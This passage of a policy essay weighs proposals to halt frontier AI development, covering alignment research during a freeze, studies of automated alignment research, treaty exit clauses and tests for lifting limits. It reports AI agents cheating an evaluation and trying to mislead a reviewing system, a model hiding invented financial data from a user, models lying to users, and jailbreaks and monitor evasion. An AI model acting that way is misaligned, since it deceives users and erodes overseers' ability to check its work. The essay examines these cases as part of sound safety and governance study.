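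If later generations can lift the ban, one of them might build superintelligence before it is safe. A ban they cannot lift would have to stay in force even if they had excellent reasons to lift it, including proof that the danger had passed. It would also fail Katzke's test for an acceptable endgame, which requires that humanity keep its options open. Bostrom worries that a temporary pause might become a permanent ban without anyone deciding that it should.

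Lifland avoids this problem by giving the ban a purpose beyond remaining in force. The version of Plan S he finds most attractive would halt progress for at least three to five years and then raise capabilities very slowly. Even with a very stable deal, he would want to reach superintelligence within roughly 30–100 years. The two missile treaties of unlimited duration each lasted about as long as the lower end of that range.

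## Can alignment research mature while AI capability is frozen?

Most people who propose a halt expect it to end once researchers have solved alignment. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting theirs only when, among other things, the alignment field has a years-long record of solving problems and experts agree that its methods work. It would be hard to judge whether the field had reached that point. Researchers would also have to make the progress during a freeze, which would take away some of the resources they now use.

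Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, uses an economic model of an AI company to show that extra time is valuable only if safety research turns it into protection. Nobody knows how productive that research is. If it is productive, a short delay adds a lot of safety, but if not, meeting the same limit on danger can take years.

One strategy in Gan's model resembles a freeze. The company first gives all its compute to safety research, then develops AI along the path it would have followed at full speed. In a related model from *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a company at full speed gives 5% of its compute to safety research for 18 months. If its compute stayed constant, it could do the same amount of safety work in about 27 days by stopping everything else.

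That makes a freeze appear to sacrifice very little. But the calculation treats research as something computers produce at a steady rate, and the model assumes that what researchers learn now will still keep later, stronger systems safe. Much of the dispute over halts is about whether lessons from today's models would apply to a superintelligence at all.

### What a freeze would supply and what it would cut

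Alignment research depends on at least five things, and the draft agreement would affect each of them differently.

| Input | Under the draft agreement |
|---|---|
| Years of thought | Many more, for as long as the agreement lasts |
| Researchers | Probably more, if people leave capability research |
| Compute for experiments | Plenty for small experiments, little for large training runs |
| Stronger models to study | None |
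| AI assistance | Existing models only |

A freeze would give alignment researchers time above all. Companies now release new models every few months, and researchers have often barely begun to understand one before the next appears. If the models stopped changing, researchers could spend ten years studying how one works. Theorists would lose almost nothing, since they need little equipment.

The freeze might also bring more people into alignment research. A halt would leave many of the leading companies' 5,000 or so technical staff with less to do, and if a fifth moved to alignment, the field would gain 1,000 experienced engineers and scientists. Governments would probably have to pay for this work, because AI companies fund much of today's safety research with money from investors who expect better models.

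Under the agreement, researchers would have no model stronger than the ones that already exist. They could partly make up for this by comparing existing models, for instance by checking whether a safety method that worked on the models of 2023 also works on those of 2026. This would give them some evidence of how well methods carry over to more capable systems. But a method that passed this test would still have to carry over across a much larger gap in capability.

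### Why MIRI wants to allow for decades

Scher and colleagues argue that governments should prepare for a long halt, which they could always shorten, because experts disagree widely about how difficult alignment is. They don't claim to know that alignment will take decades. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough.

Scher and colleagues are pessimistic partly because easier problems remain unsolved. Users can still trick leading models into giving answers that the developers tried to prevent. Models also lie to users and cheat on tasks, despite their developers' best efforts. Scher and colleagues expect much tougher problems to appear only when AI has become so capable that humanity could not recover from a mistake.

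This last point is also a problem for a freeze. If the hardest problems appear only in very capable systems, researchers who study weaker ones will never see them, and would have to predict and solve them in advance, mostly by theory. A supporter of the freeze can reply that this is why the work may take decades, and that it is still better than first meeting the problems in a system nobody can switch off. That seems right, but it means the extra time must produce a kind of understanding that the field has so far been unable to reach.

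AI companies hope to speed up alignment research by having AI do much of it. Scher and colleagues grant that this might work if the companies had a detailed plan and were far more careful than they are now, but they think it would be irresponsible to rely on it. An early AGI might not be capable enough to solve the problem quickly. A more capable one would have a better chance, but would also be more dangerous. The approach requires either that the AI is already aligned or that its operators can get useful work out of a misaligned one. Scher and colleagues consider both unlikely, and doubt that anyone could be justifiably confident of having achieved either.

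They also want time for problems other than alignment, such as mass unemployment and the concentration of power. These might take years to deal with even if alignment turned out to be easy, so the halt could outlast the alignment research.

### The case for stronger models

Critics of the draft agree that alignment might take decades, but they don't think it has to. If it could take five or ten years, the speed of the research matters a great deal, and a ban on AI research would slow it down. These critics would rather allow as much alignment research as possible, using the most capable models that people can study at little risk.

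Stronger models would make better research assistants. They would also make better test subjects, because a system closer to being able to seize power is more likely to show the behaviour that researchers need to prevent. The assistants would not have to be trustworthy, because researchers in AI control develop ways to get useful work from a model that may be misaligned, such as having another system check what it does. Some supporters of Plan A think such methods could work even on AI that is moderately better than people in certain fields, though they are not confident.

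Lifland's version of the argument starts from the risk that the deal will collapse. If it collapsed after three years, a world that had frozen AI would have done much less useful research in that time than a world that had carefully kept developing AI and used the improving models for research.

Sceptics answer that any AI able to do the hard parts of alignment research would already be too dangerous to use. Some add that AI is now improving at tasks other than those holding alignment research back, so stronger models would not speed it up much.

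To compare these positions, suppose, as before, that resuming development after T years of research at a frozen level of AI goes well with probability 1 − 0.8e^(−T/20), and that any breakdown of the deal before then is catastrophic. If stronger models make the research m times as fast, the probability becomes 1 − 0.8e^(−mT/20), but the stronger models also have a chance c of causing a catastrophe themselves. The table shows how large c can be before the freeze becomes the better choice, assuming each plan lasts for the time that gives it the best chance of going well.

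| Yearly hazard of the deal | Research 1.2 times as fast | Research 3 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.086 | 7% | 39% |
| 0.01 | 5% | 23% |
| 0.002 | 2% | 9% |

If the deal is as fragile as Lifland fears and the assistants are very helpful, a 39% risk from the stronger models would be worth taking, because most plans to wait would end badly anyway. Even a 3% risk would be too high if the deal were sturdy and the assistants helped only slightly. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how two people could agree about how dangerous stronger models are and still disagree about the freeze, because only one of them expects the deal to last.

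The risk c has to include both the chance that an AI escapes or seizes power and the chance that AI assistants produce research that convinces people a dangerous system is safe.

### Could safety research get an exception?

Some defenders of the draft think its critics exaggerate the problem. If a government's safety team could not continue without a very large experiment, it could apply to the governing body, which could ask independent researchers whether the experiment was necessary. If they said it was, the body might even commission a data centre for it.

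Much alignment research could continue under the draft agreement because it would fall outside the restrictions in Article VIII. For the rest, researchers can ask the Research Controls division to change which research it monitors and which it bans. The draft's exceptions to the training limit also cover safety evaluations.

In practice, alignment research would be hard to separate from capability research, because some of it also makes AI more useful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, trains a model to give the answers that people prefer. Safety researchers helped to develop it, and it later became one of the techniques that made ChatGPT a commercial success. An official reviewing a proposal to develop it might reasonably have classed it as either kind of research.

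Politics could make exceptions rarer than the text allows. Either the US or China could veto the other's safety experiment if it suspected a disguised capability project. Officials would also have an incentive to reject experiments, because they would be blamed if an approved one went wrong, while nobody would notice the discovery that a rejected one might have led to.

Another difficulty is that someone would have to train the stronger test subjects. If the governing body approved a stronger model whenever researchers made a good case, the freeze would gradually turn into something like Plan A. If it almost never approved one, the critics' objection would stand.

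### What AI could do for alignment research in 2026

By 2026 researchers had begun to measure how much AI can help with alignment research. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) raises the question of whether language models could be used to align themselves. In its experiment, AI agents looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, a rough stand-in for people supervising an AI smarter than they are. Anthropic reports that the agents outperformed human researchers.

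A larger test followed in August, described in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). Teams of AI agents tried to fix ten known faults in small language models, including deception, flattery of the user's opinions, invented facts and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Five agents, each running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, worked on a fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent would read the literature and the other agents' results, propose a training method, write it up and apply it to the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program then scored the result.

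For each test b, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

closed(b) = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

Each fault had three to five such tests, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the results. A method therefore had to improve the result on every test to score above zero. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. They kept one safety test hidden from the agents to check whether the improvement was real.

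The agents made progress on all ten faults. Their best methods improved results on the hidden tests and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 human researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the ten faults. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The best AI method beat the best human method on all seven faults, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. According to Anthropic, the agents achieved 85% of the possible improvement on deception, and the humans achieved 20%.

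The comparison favored the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The agents could test a method, see the score and try again, while the researchers submitted an idea and never saw it run. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts, so it partly reflects luck. More surprisingly, the agents did no better when they started from a human idea than when they chose their own direction.

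In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early, partly trained version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, it found a set of about 2,400 training examples that raised the model's safety score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. So a model can help align one slightly stronger than itself, at least for faults that people already know how to measure.

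A freeze would hardly interfere with the main experiment. On the usual assumption of 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, a half-hour training run on one chip uses about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. One such run for each of the 1,601 methods the agents proposed would use about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than a third of the amount for which the draft requires approval. People could also keep using Opus 4.8 if the freeze began after its release. If states had adopted the draft when Scher and colleagues published it in November 2025, Opus 4.8 would not exist. Critics can fairly point out that each year in which companies kept building has improved the assistants that would be available during a freeze.

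The result is much weaker evidence about superintelligence. The agents could improve quickly because every attempt received a score. Chen and colleagues warn that some faults have no test, because they are new or seemed too minor in weaker models, and that these could become dangerous in stronger ones. Other faults may appear only when an AI works on its own for days, which makes each experiment slow. The study's original title was *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to well-characterized failures.

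Chen and colleagues also found that the agents cheated in 39 of the 1,601 cases. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score, but in eight it tried to mislead the system that reviewed its proposals. None of the methods that the study reports came from these attempts. However, the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and a more capable agent might.

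### Research without a score

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI agent on work for which no score is available. The test used the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other asked how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model has changed. The agent, running on Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 of access to the model and extra computing power to answer each question. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed what the agent had written.

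They rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents handled the engineering but lacked judgement. They ran hundreds of experiments and fixed technical faults with almost no help, although nine of the eleven collaborators who made a prediction had expected them to get stuck. But the agent working on personas planned to explore ideas for 42 hours and settled on an approach after five. Both agents dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests, and both finished with more than half of their money unspent. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of rethinking the research.

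Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same weaknesses. Two papers are a very small sample, though. The reviewers also knew they were reading an AI's work, and they had already answered the question in their own way. Newer models may do better, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some.

The two studies suggest that the AI of mid-2026 could speed up alignment research wherever people can specify in advance what success looks like. Nobody can yet do that for aligning a superintelligence. Neither study involved one, and neither shows whether stronger models would acquire the judgement that present models lack before they became dangerous. Both sides of the dispute can use this evidence, because if present models are poor at the hardest work, a freeze gives up little help today but also gives up whatever help the next few generations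 would have provided.

Better judgement might not be enough either. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) argues that a plan in which each generation of AI helps researchers assess the next could end in disaster even if no AI tried to sabotage the work. Researchers cannot safely give a very powerful AI the chance to seize control and see whether it does, so they must decide what to infer from indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models. People are often bad at such decisions. Training an AI on human approval would teach it to produce work that looks right to people, so the mistakes that remained would tend to be the ones people miss.

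Combining the evidence is also difficult. Suppose five studies each have a 20% chance of wrongly finding a system safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five are wrong is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. But if there is a 5% chance that all five share a false assumption, the chance that all are wrong is at least 5%, more than 150 times higher. Bowkis and colleagues expect shared errors to be a bigger problem for research done by AI than for research done by humans, because copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes.

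Human researchers make shared mistakes too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travels through an invisible substance called the aether, and gave up the idea only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. A long freeze would allow time for similar corrections. But an experiment helped to settle the aether question, and during a freeze researchers could not run the most important experiment for alignment, which is testing their methods on more capable AI.

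### Smarter people instead of smarter machines

Some supporters of a long halt would rather make researchers cleverer than build more capable AI. Yudkowsky and Soares favour this route, and some of Plan A's supporters see it as a fallback if stronger AI proves too hard to control. A cleverer researcher would still have human motives, which other people broadly understand. The draft agreement would not prevent this work, since it allows medical research to continue.

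The most promising method is probably reprogenetics, which means choosing or altering the genes of future children. One advocate thinks that in a single generation it could very likely raise intelligence by two standard deviations, or 30 IQ points, and quite likely by three to six. Another expects the genetic engineering of embryos to work within a couple of decades.

Simply choosing among embryos would achieve much less. If parents pick the one with the best genetic score out of n, the expected gain in IQ points is roughly

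15 × i(n) × √(R²/2).

Here i(n) is how far the best of n embryos typically stands above their average, which is 1.54 standard deviations for ten embryos. R² is the share of the variance in IQ that the genetic score predicts, and the 2 reflects that siblings have only about half the genetic variance of the whole population. If the score predicts 10% of the variance, the gain is about 5 points. Even if it predicted half, the gain would be less than 12. A gain of 30 points would require other techniques, such as editing many genes or repeating the selection over several generations of cells in a laboratory, and nobody has shown that either is safe for making a child.

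It also matters which of the advocate's figures is right. A gain of two standard deviations would take an average child to an IQ of 130, which about one person in 44 already reaches. That is roughly 180 million people worldwide, and they have not solved alignment. A gain of six would take the child to a level that perhaps one person in a billion reaches, if the bell curve holds that far out. The claim that enhancement would transform alignment research therefore depends on gains near the top of the range, or on parents who are already exceptional. The advocate admits that the benefit of each extra genetic change might shrink as the changes accumulate, though he thinks this unlikely.

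If the technique took 20 years to develop and the first children to benefit from it took another 25 to become researchers, the regime would have to last 45 years before they started work. A deal with a 1% chance of failing each year would have a 64% chance of lasting that long. At the constant annual failure rate implied by Lifland's estimate, the chance would be 1–2%.

Enhancing adults would avoid most of this wait. But it looks harder, because an editing tool would have to reach a huge number of brain cells, and some genes may act only while the brain is growing. One researcher who published a hopeful plan for adult gene editing now calls the plan very overoptimistic, and thinks it would need major breakthroughs in both editing genes and getting the tools to the cells. He still thinks a large project should attempt them.

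Brain–computer interfaces, which connect the brain directly to a computer, are another possibility. One commenter on Plan A imagined gains of three to four standard deviations from them, but Kokotajlo and the advocate of reprogenetics both doubt it. Existing implants mainly help people with paralysis or other disabilities, for instance by letting them move a cursor, and nobody has shown that such a device can make a healthy person much better at research.

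Enhancement is also in tension with the case for restraint, because the more ambitious forms of reprogenetics would require governments to abandon the norm against editing embryos, one of the better examples of people declining to use a tempting technology. Very clever people might be as good at finding the efficient learning algorithm that Byrnes fears as they are at alignment research, and a covert project could recruit them. They would also still have only weak models to test their ideas on, so they too might eventually have to ask for permission to train a stronger one.

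## Who would decide that the limits can be lifted, and on what evidence?

During a halt, anyone who wanted to train a stronger model, whether to test a safety method or to sell the result, would need permission. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would both have to agree to raise the limits permanently, because they initially make up the Executive Council. But the articles on revision and duration contain no test for deciding whether to raise them.

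Finke's 2026 paper is about this omission. Finke notes that most work on limiting AI has focused on the restrictions, although governments would want to know how an agreement would end before they signed it. A relaxation condition may only loosen the limits, or it may end the agreement altogether. Finke calls the second kind a termination condition.

### How treaties end

Finke examined nine treaties on weapons and the environment and found that none specifies an achievement that would end it. Their exit clauses mostly cover members that want to leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose. START, the 1991 treaty that cut American and Soviet nuclear forces, ran for 15 years, and either side could leave on six months' notice if extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests. Members of the Paris climate agreement could leave on a year's notice once it had been in force for three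 years, and the US has used this clause twice. The treaty that bans nuclear weapons doesn't let a member leave while it is at war.

An AI halt is unusual because most of its supporters eventually want what it forbids. Members of a weapons treaty don't hope to build more warheads once they have learned to make them safe, so the treaty has little need for a condition for lifting its limits after such a success.

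If a treaty has no exit clause, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) supplies some default rules. All the parties can agree to end a treaty at any time. But a single member may not leave a treaty without an exit clause unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies such a right. A member can also appeal to a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if three things are true:

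- The parties did not foresee the change.
- The earlier circumstances were an essential reason for their consent.
- The change radically transforms what they still have to do.

Finke finds it hard to predict which changes would qualify, but suggests one likely case is a country outside the agreement gaining a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members have. A member might struggle to argue that this was unforeseen, though, because Scher and colleagues discuss such countries at length and real negotiators probably would too.

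A breakthrough in alignment might not count either. Hungary abandoned a treaty with Czechoslovakia on building dams across the Danube, and defended its decision partly by arguing that people now knew more about the environmental damage. In 1997, the International Court of Justice rejected that argument, partly because advances in environmental knowledge were not completely unforeseen. Advances in alignment would be even easier to foresee, since the hope of achieving them is a main reason for the halt.

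A treaty without an exit clause could remain binding long after the danger had passed, unless every member agreed to end it. But the law probably wouldn't stop a great power determined to leave. The US has never ratified the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, though it accepts much of the convention as customary law.

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would last indefinitely, but members could withdraw. A departing state would have to hand over its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment or disable them under supervision. If it later tried to build superintelligence, the remaining members could still attack its facilities. Withdrawing would therefore not give a state a lawful way to build superintelligence. The Council would invite all members to a review conference every three years, but only the Council could amend the agreement.

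### What makes a good condition?

Finke proposes four criteria for judging a relaxation condition:

- Accuracy: states can meet the condition only if the danger has really fallen.
- Verifiability: everyone can tell whether states have met it.
- Sovereignty: members keep enough control over their own affairs that they would rather stay than cheat.
- Precedent: similar conditions have worked in earlier treaties.

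Conditions for lifting the limits that are easy to verify tend to be less accurate measures of the danger. Anyone can check whether five years have passed, for example, but the date is poor evidence of whether the danger has fallen. Progress in alignment is much better evidence, but it is much harder to check. The condition also has to stay accurate when companies with billions at stake are trying to meet it with as little effort as possible.

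Finke ranks accuracy first, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. This ranking assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s and expect large economic gains from building it safely. If they expected smaller gains, lifting the limits at the right moment would matter less to them. The table gives Finke's ratings.

| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
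|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition at all | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| Absence of AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global development project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| A condition to be specified later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

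An agreement with no condition for lifting its limits could still end by unanimous consent, which would be some evidence that the danger had fallen. But it could also continue after everyone was safe. A fixed time limit, followed by a conference on whether to renew, makes that less likely. However, companies that expected no renewal could spend the period preparing to build, and lobbyists would know when to apply pressure. A time limit also doesn't guarantee that the agreement will end. The Non-Proliferation Treaty originally ran for 25 years, but in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely.

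Withdrawal after extraordinary events leaves the judgement to each state, and others may reject that judgement, as many did with North Korea's.

A good safety record might be another reason to relax the limits. People would still be using existing models, so a lack of serious incidents would be some evidence that society could cope with them. One database lists 370 AI-related incidents in 2025 and attributes 211 of them to malicious actors. But somebody who wanted to keep the limits could cause incidents deliberately. Even a record with no incidents would be weak evidence about forbidden models, because it would only cover permitted ones, so Finke's medium rating for accuracy seems generous.

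Finke rates progress in preparedness as the most accurate condition for lifting the limits. Preparedness covers alignment research as well as society's ability to cope with things like cyberattacks and mass unemployment. Members could appoint a council of experts and raise the limits when it approved, but they would first have to decide what to ask it. They might ask how likely human extinction would be over the next 25 years, with and without the agreement. A government that worried more about unemployment, or would accept more risk than the experts, might not want their answer to bind it.

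Members could instead give the council a list of narrower problems, like the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics, and relax the limits when researchers had solved them. Finke describes several technical candidates:

- Proof: researchers extract the algorithms that an AI has learned and prove that they meet a safety requirement. Many developers treat this as intractable.
- Resistance to misuse: well-paid testers try to make a capable model produce harmful answers and fail.
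- Interpretability: researchers list all the concepts a model uses and explain its outputs in terms of them.

Judging whether a model's safeguards work has already proved harder than it looked. In one experiment, testers spent about 3,000 hours attacking a model's safeguards, and none of them obtained harmful answers in all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. If the parties to an agreement had relied on the first result, they would have relaxed the limits too soon.

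Finke does not recommend any of these tests and thinks none would be sufficient alone. Another option would be to restrict dangerous abilities directly, such as an AI's ability to copy itself without help. If the restriction covered exactly the dangerous abilities, it would never need relaxing. But nobody can yet define such abilities in a way that determined developers couldn't get around.

### The conditions in existing proposals

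In the main text of their paper, Scher and colleagues suggest four conditions for lifting the limits: a track record in the alignment field, a consensus that its methods work, strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a cautious global development project under international monitoring. They add that leaders may first want to deal with problems such as unemployment and the concentration of power, and that the details remain open to debate.

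Each extra condition reduces the chance that states lift the limits too early, but also the chance that they ever lift them. If states had a 70% chance of meeting each of four independent conditions within 30 years, they would have a 24% chance of meeting all four. The real conditions overlap, so the chance would probably be somewhat higher.

The October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, which Scher and colleagues cite, calls for a prohibition that would be lifted only with strong public support and a broad scientific consensus that development "will be done safely and controllably", according to the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reports more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates and political figures from the left and the right.

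The statement's scientific condition is stricter than the one Scher and colleagues propose. They ask for agreement that alignment methods work, whereas the statement requires agreement that people will actually build superintelligence safely. Even if the methods work, a hurried company might still build it unsafely. Neither document specifies how many scientists make a consensus, but the field was clearly some way from one in 2023. In a survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of the AI researchers who responded saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task.

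Public support is easier to measure, at least in countries where people can speak freely. A comment under plex's forum post *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) cites a poll in which 64% of respondents opposed developing superhuman AI until somebody proves it safe, and 5% supported the current fast, unregulated development. But the statement doesn't specify which countries' publics have to agree. A poll in China might mostly measure government policy, and an advertising campaign could change opinion elsewhere without making AI any safer. Public support seems more useful as an additional requirement than as evidence about the danger.

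In the conference version of their paper, Scher and colleagues present their agreement as an example of what the statement's prohibition could look like in practice. Yet the US and China could lift the agreement's limits without consulting scientists or the public.

### Testing weak systems to learn about strong ones

If a condition for lifting the limits depends on alignment, whoever decides has to predict whether an alignment method would work on a superintelligence. That prediction is difficult because a halt leaves researchers with only weak models to test.

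Suppose that, before any tests, experts give a new method a 20% chance of working. They have a test that passes 90% of the methods that would work and 10% of the methods that wouldn't. If the new method passes, the chance that it works is

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 69%.

The test is quite accurate and passes only a small share of bad methods. But bad methods are four times as common as good ones, so a method that passes still has nearly a one-in-three chance of being bad.

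Passing a second test of the same quality would raise the chance to 95% if the two tests' errors were independent. But tests on weak models may all miss the same faults. Suppose one bad method in 20 has a fault that appears only in a superintelligence, so that the method passes every test as often as a good one does. Suppose also that the first test still passes 10% of bad methods overall. Passing the second test would then raise the chance only to 82%, and passing more tests of this kind could not raise it above 83%.

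Developers could also get a bad method through by making enough attempts. If a company submitted 20 bad methods, and each had an independent 10% chance of passing, there would be an 88% chance that at least one passed. So the council would need to know about the failed attempts as well as any that passed.

OpenAI faced a small-scale version of this problem in 2026. As its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains, the company let a few employees use a model trained for long tasks, and the model failed in ways that existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, used the failures to design new evaluations and safeguards, and then restored limited access. This is a sensible way to learn when mistakes are survivable, but a council that approved a misaligned superintelligence might be unable to pause it.

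The following month, OpenAI put its largest planned training run on hold and trained smaller systems to gather more evidence of alignment, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. This required the same kind of inference from smaller systems to larger ones, though the gap was presumably much narrower than the one between today's models and superintelligence.

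Tests also become less informative if researchers can't tell why a model behaves well. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines monitorability as how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes down its plan to cheat is easier to monitor than one that leaves the plan out. Some models already try to conceal things. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* describes one that left itself instructions to invent missing financial data and hide this from the user. Investigators could read those instructions, but they might not be able to read the ones a later model leaves.

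If monitorability declined in the example above until the test passed 30% of bad methods instead of 10%, a method that passed would have only a 43% chance of working. In September 2026, OpenAI wrote that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". If one of the leading developers thinks this about ordinary scaling, the evidence for lifting a ban on superintelligence is presumably a long way off.

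### Asking the builder to make the case

States could require anyone who wants to exceed the limits to submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. States would then not have to settle on a test in advance. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the idea to safety-critical industries. A safety case typically divides a main claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each, so that reviewers can look for the weakest claim.

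Suppose a laboratory wants to train a model with ten times the permitted compute. It could argue that the model would be too weak to cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would contain the model even if it tried to cause one, or that the model would not try. The first argument stops working as models improve. The second may last longer, but few people would trust safeguards to hold a superintelligence forever. To get the limits lifted altogether, the laboratory would probably need to show that the model would not try, which requires a solution to alignment.

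A safety case can make gaps in the evidence easier to find, but it cannot supply the missing evidence. It can also make a weak argument look thorough. If a case depends on ten independent claims and each is 95% likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is only about 60%.

OpenAI has recently introduced safety cases but acknowledges that it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm. During training, it depends heavily on isolating models from the internet. In August 2026, it kept many projects involving its Astra model on hold until it could move them to more secure systems. This is a small-scale example of a limit that lifts once a condition is met, and OpenAI both set the condition and judges whether it has met it. An internal advisory group may review such decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. An international agreement would need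 reviewers who had no stake in the outcome and could examine the models directly.

Finke would like AI companies to turn their release rules into conditions that an agreement could use. That would be a large change, because a company's rules generally state what is necessary to release a particular model, while a condition for relaxing the limits has to be sufficient for letting everyone train more powerful models.

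Some defenders of the draft by Scher and colleagues think more detail would be pointless now, because the governing body could decide once developers began to produce credible safety cases, and the people deciding would know far more than anyone does today. This is reasonable for the technical details. But the two governments could still disagree about whether a safety case was credible, and the draft would leave the limits in place until they agreed.

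### Lifting too early, or never

How strong the evidence must be depends on the cost of each mistake. Let p be the chance that a method works, L the loss from lifting the limits if it doesn't, and D the loss from waiting until the next review if it does. Ignoring other dangers, lifting the limits is better than waiting if (1 − p)L is less than pD, which means that

p > L / (L + D).

A government that thinks lifting the limits too early is nine times as bad as waiting unnecessarily should vote to lift them when p, the probability that lifting them is safe, exceeds 90%. One that thinks it is 99 times as bad should wait until p exceeds 99%. If a method has passed two independent tests and p is 95%, the first government should vote to lift the limits and the second should vote to keep them, even if they agree on all the evidence.

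The formula also suggests how a temporary halt could become permanent. The harm from waiting another three years will usually look small beside extinction, so the Council may have good grounds for refusing at every review. If hidden faults keep p from rising above 83%, more tests of the same kind will never satisfy a government that demands 90%. A government that gets tired of waiting and lowers its standard to 80% will accept a risk of at least one in six. Better evidence would reduce both dangers, while changing the standard would reduce one and increase the other.

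Some of the pressure to lift the limits early would come from companies that expected to profit and governments that expected to win the race that followed. Some likely advocates are already prominent. In September 2026, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg argued for continued rapid development, while Trump dismissed warnings of an existential threat, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*. Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's Elon Musk called for a slower pace. But all three run companies that could gain a great deal from resuming, so their support for restraint might not last through a long halt.

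Other people would have reasons to keep the limits even after the danger had fallen. A company whose best model predated the agreement would face no stronger competitor as long as the limits lasted. The inspectors would need new jobs if the limits ended. A government that expected to fall behind once development resumed could veto lifting them and cite safety. These motives are weaker than the prospect of owning a superintelligence, but under a consensus rule, either of the two governments could block any change.

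### Five years to write the conditions

Finke recommends imposing limits at once and deciding later on the conditions for relaxing them. The agreement would initially last five years, during which the members would set up a new organisation to propose those conditions. They would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic disruption of society. The members themselves would then have to accept the conditions, because Finke expects some to want laxer ones than others. If they could not agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

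The precedent is the international response to ozone depletion. In 1985, governments that were not yet sure what to restrict signed a convention that mainly committed them to research. Two years later, they agreed on binding restrictions in the Montreal Protocol. AI develops much faster than the ozone layer thinned, so Finke wants the restrictions to come first. The initial years would also give the new organisation evidence that nobody has now about how a halt affects safety research.

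Five years may be enough to write good conditions for lifting the limits, but Scher and colleagues doubt that the conditions could be met in that time. The recommendation therefore works only if the members agree to keep the limits in place after the five years.

Members could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice, compared with twelve in the draft by Scher and colleagues. Finke is concerned that a country outside the agreement might start building a frontier data centre, and the fastest such project so far took about four months. At that pace, a member that had to give twelve months' notice and did so the day construction began would still have to wait eight months after the data centre was finished. The shorter period lets members respond in time but gives everyone else less time to persuade a departing member to stay. Finke would omit the withdrawal clause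 if no outside country could catch up.

The two proposals differ most in what happens when governments disagree. Suppose that after five years the US and China each have an 80% chance of wanting to keep the limits, independently of each other. Under Finke's proposal, if they have not accepted any conditions, either government can end the limits by refusing an extension, so the limits have a 64% chance of surviving. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, either government can keep the limits in place as long as neither withdraws, which raises the chance to 96%. Finke suggests that a smaller group of members could approve the conditions, but neither the US nor China is likely to accept a group that excludes it.

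## Could the limits be raised in steps while states and companies do the building?

Finke and MIRI mostly picture a halt followed by one very large decision to relax it. Governments could instead make many smaller decisions, letting AI become more capable a step at a time and stopping whenever the next step looked dangerous. Plan A is the most detailed proposal of this kind. Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo wrote it for the AI Futures Project, which released it in July 2026 as a year-by-year scenario with over a dozen supplements. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), they think people cannot prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready. In the scenario, a deal between the US and China postpones it from 2030 to 2040.

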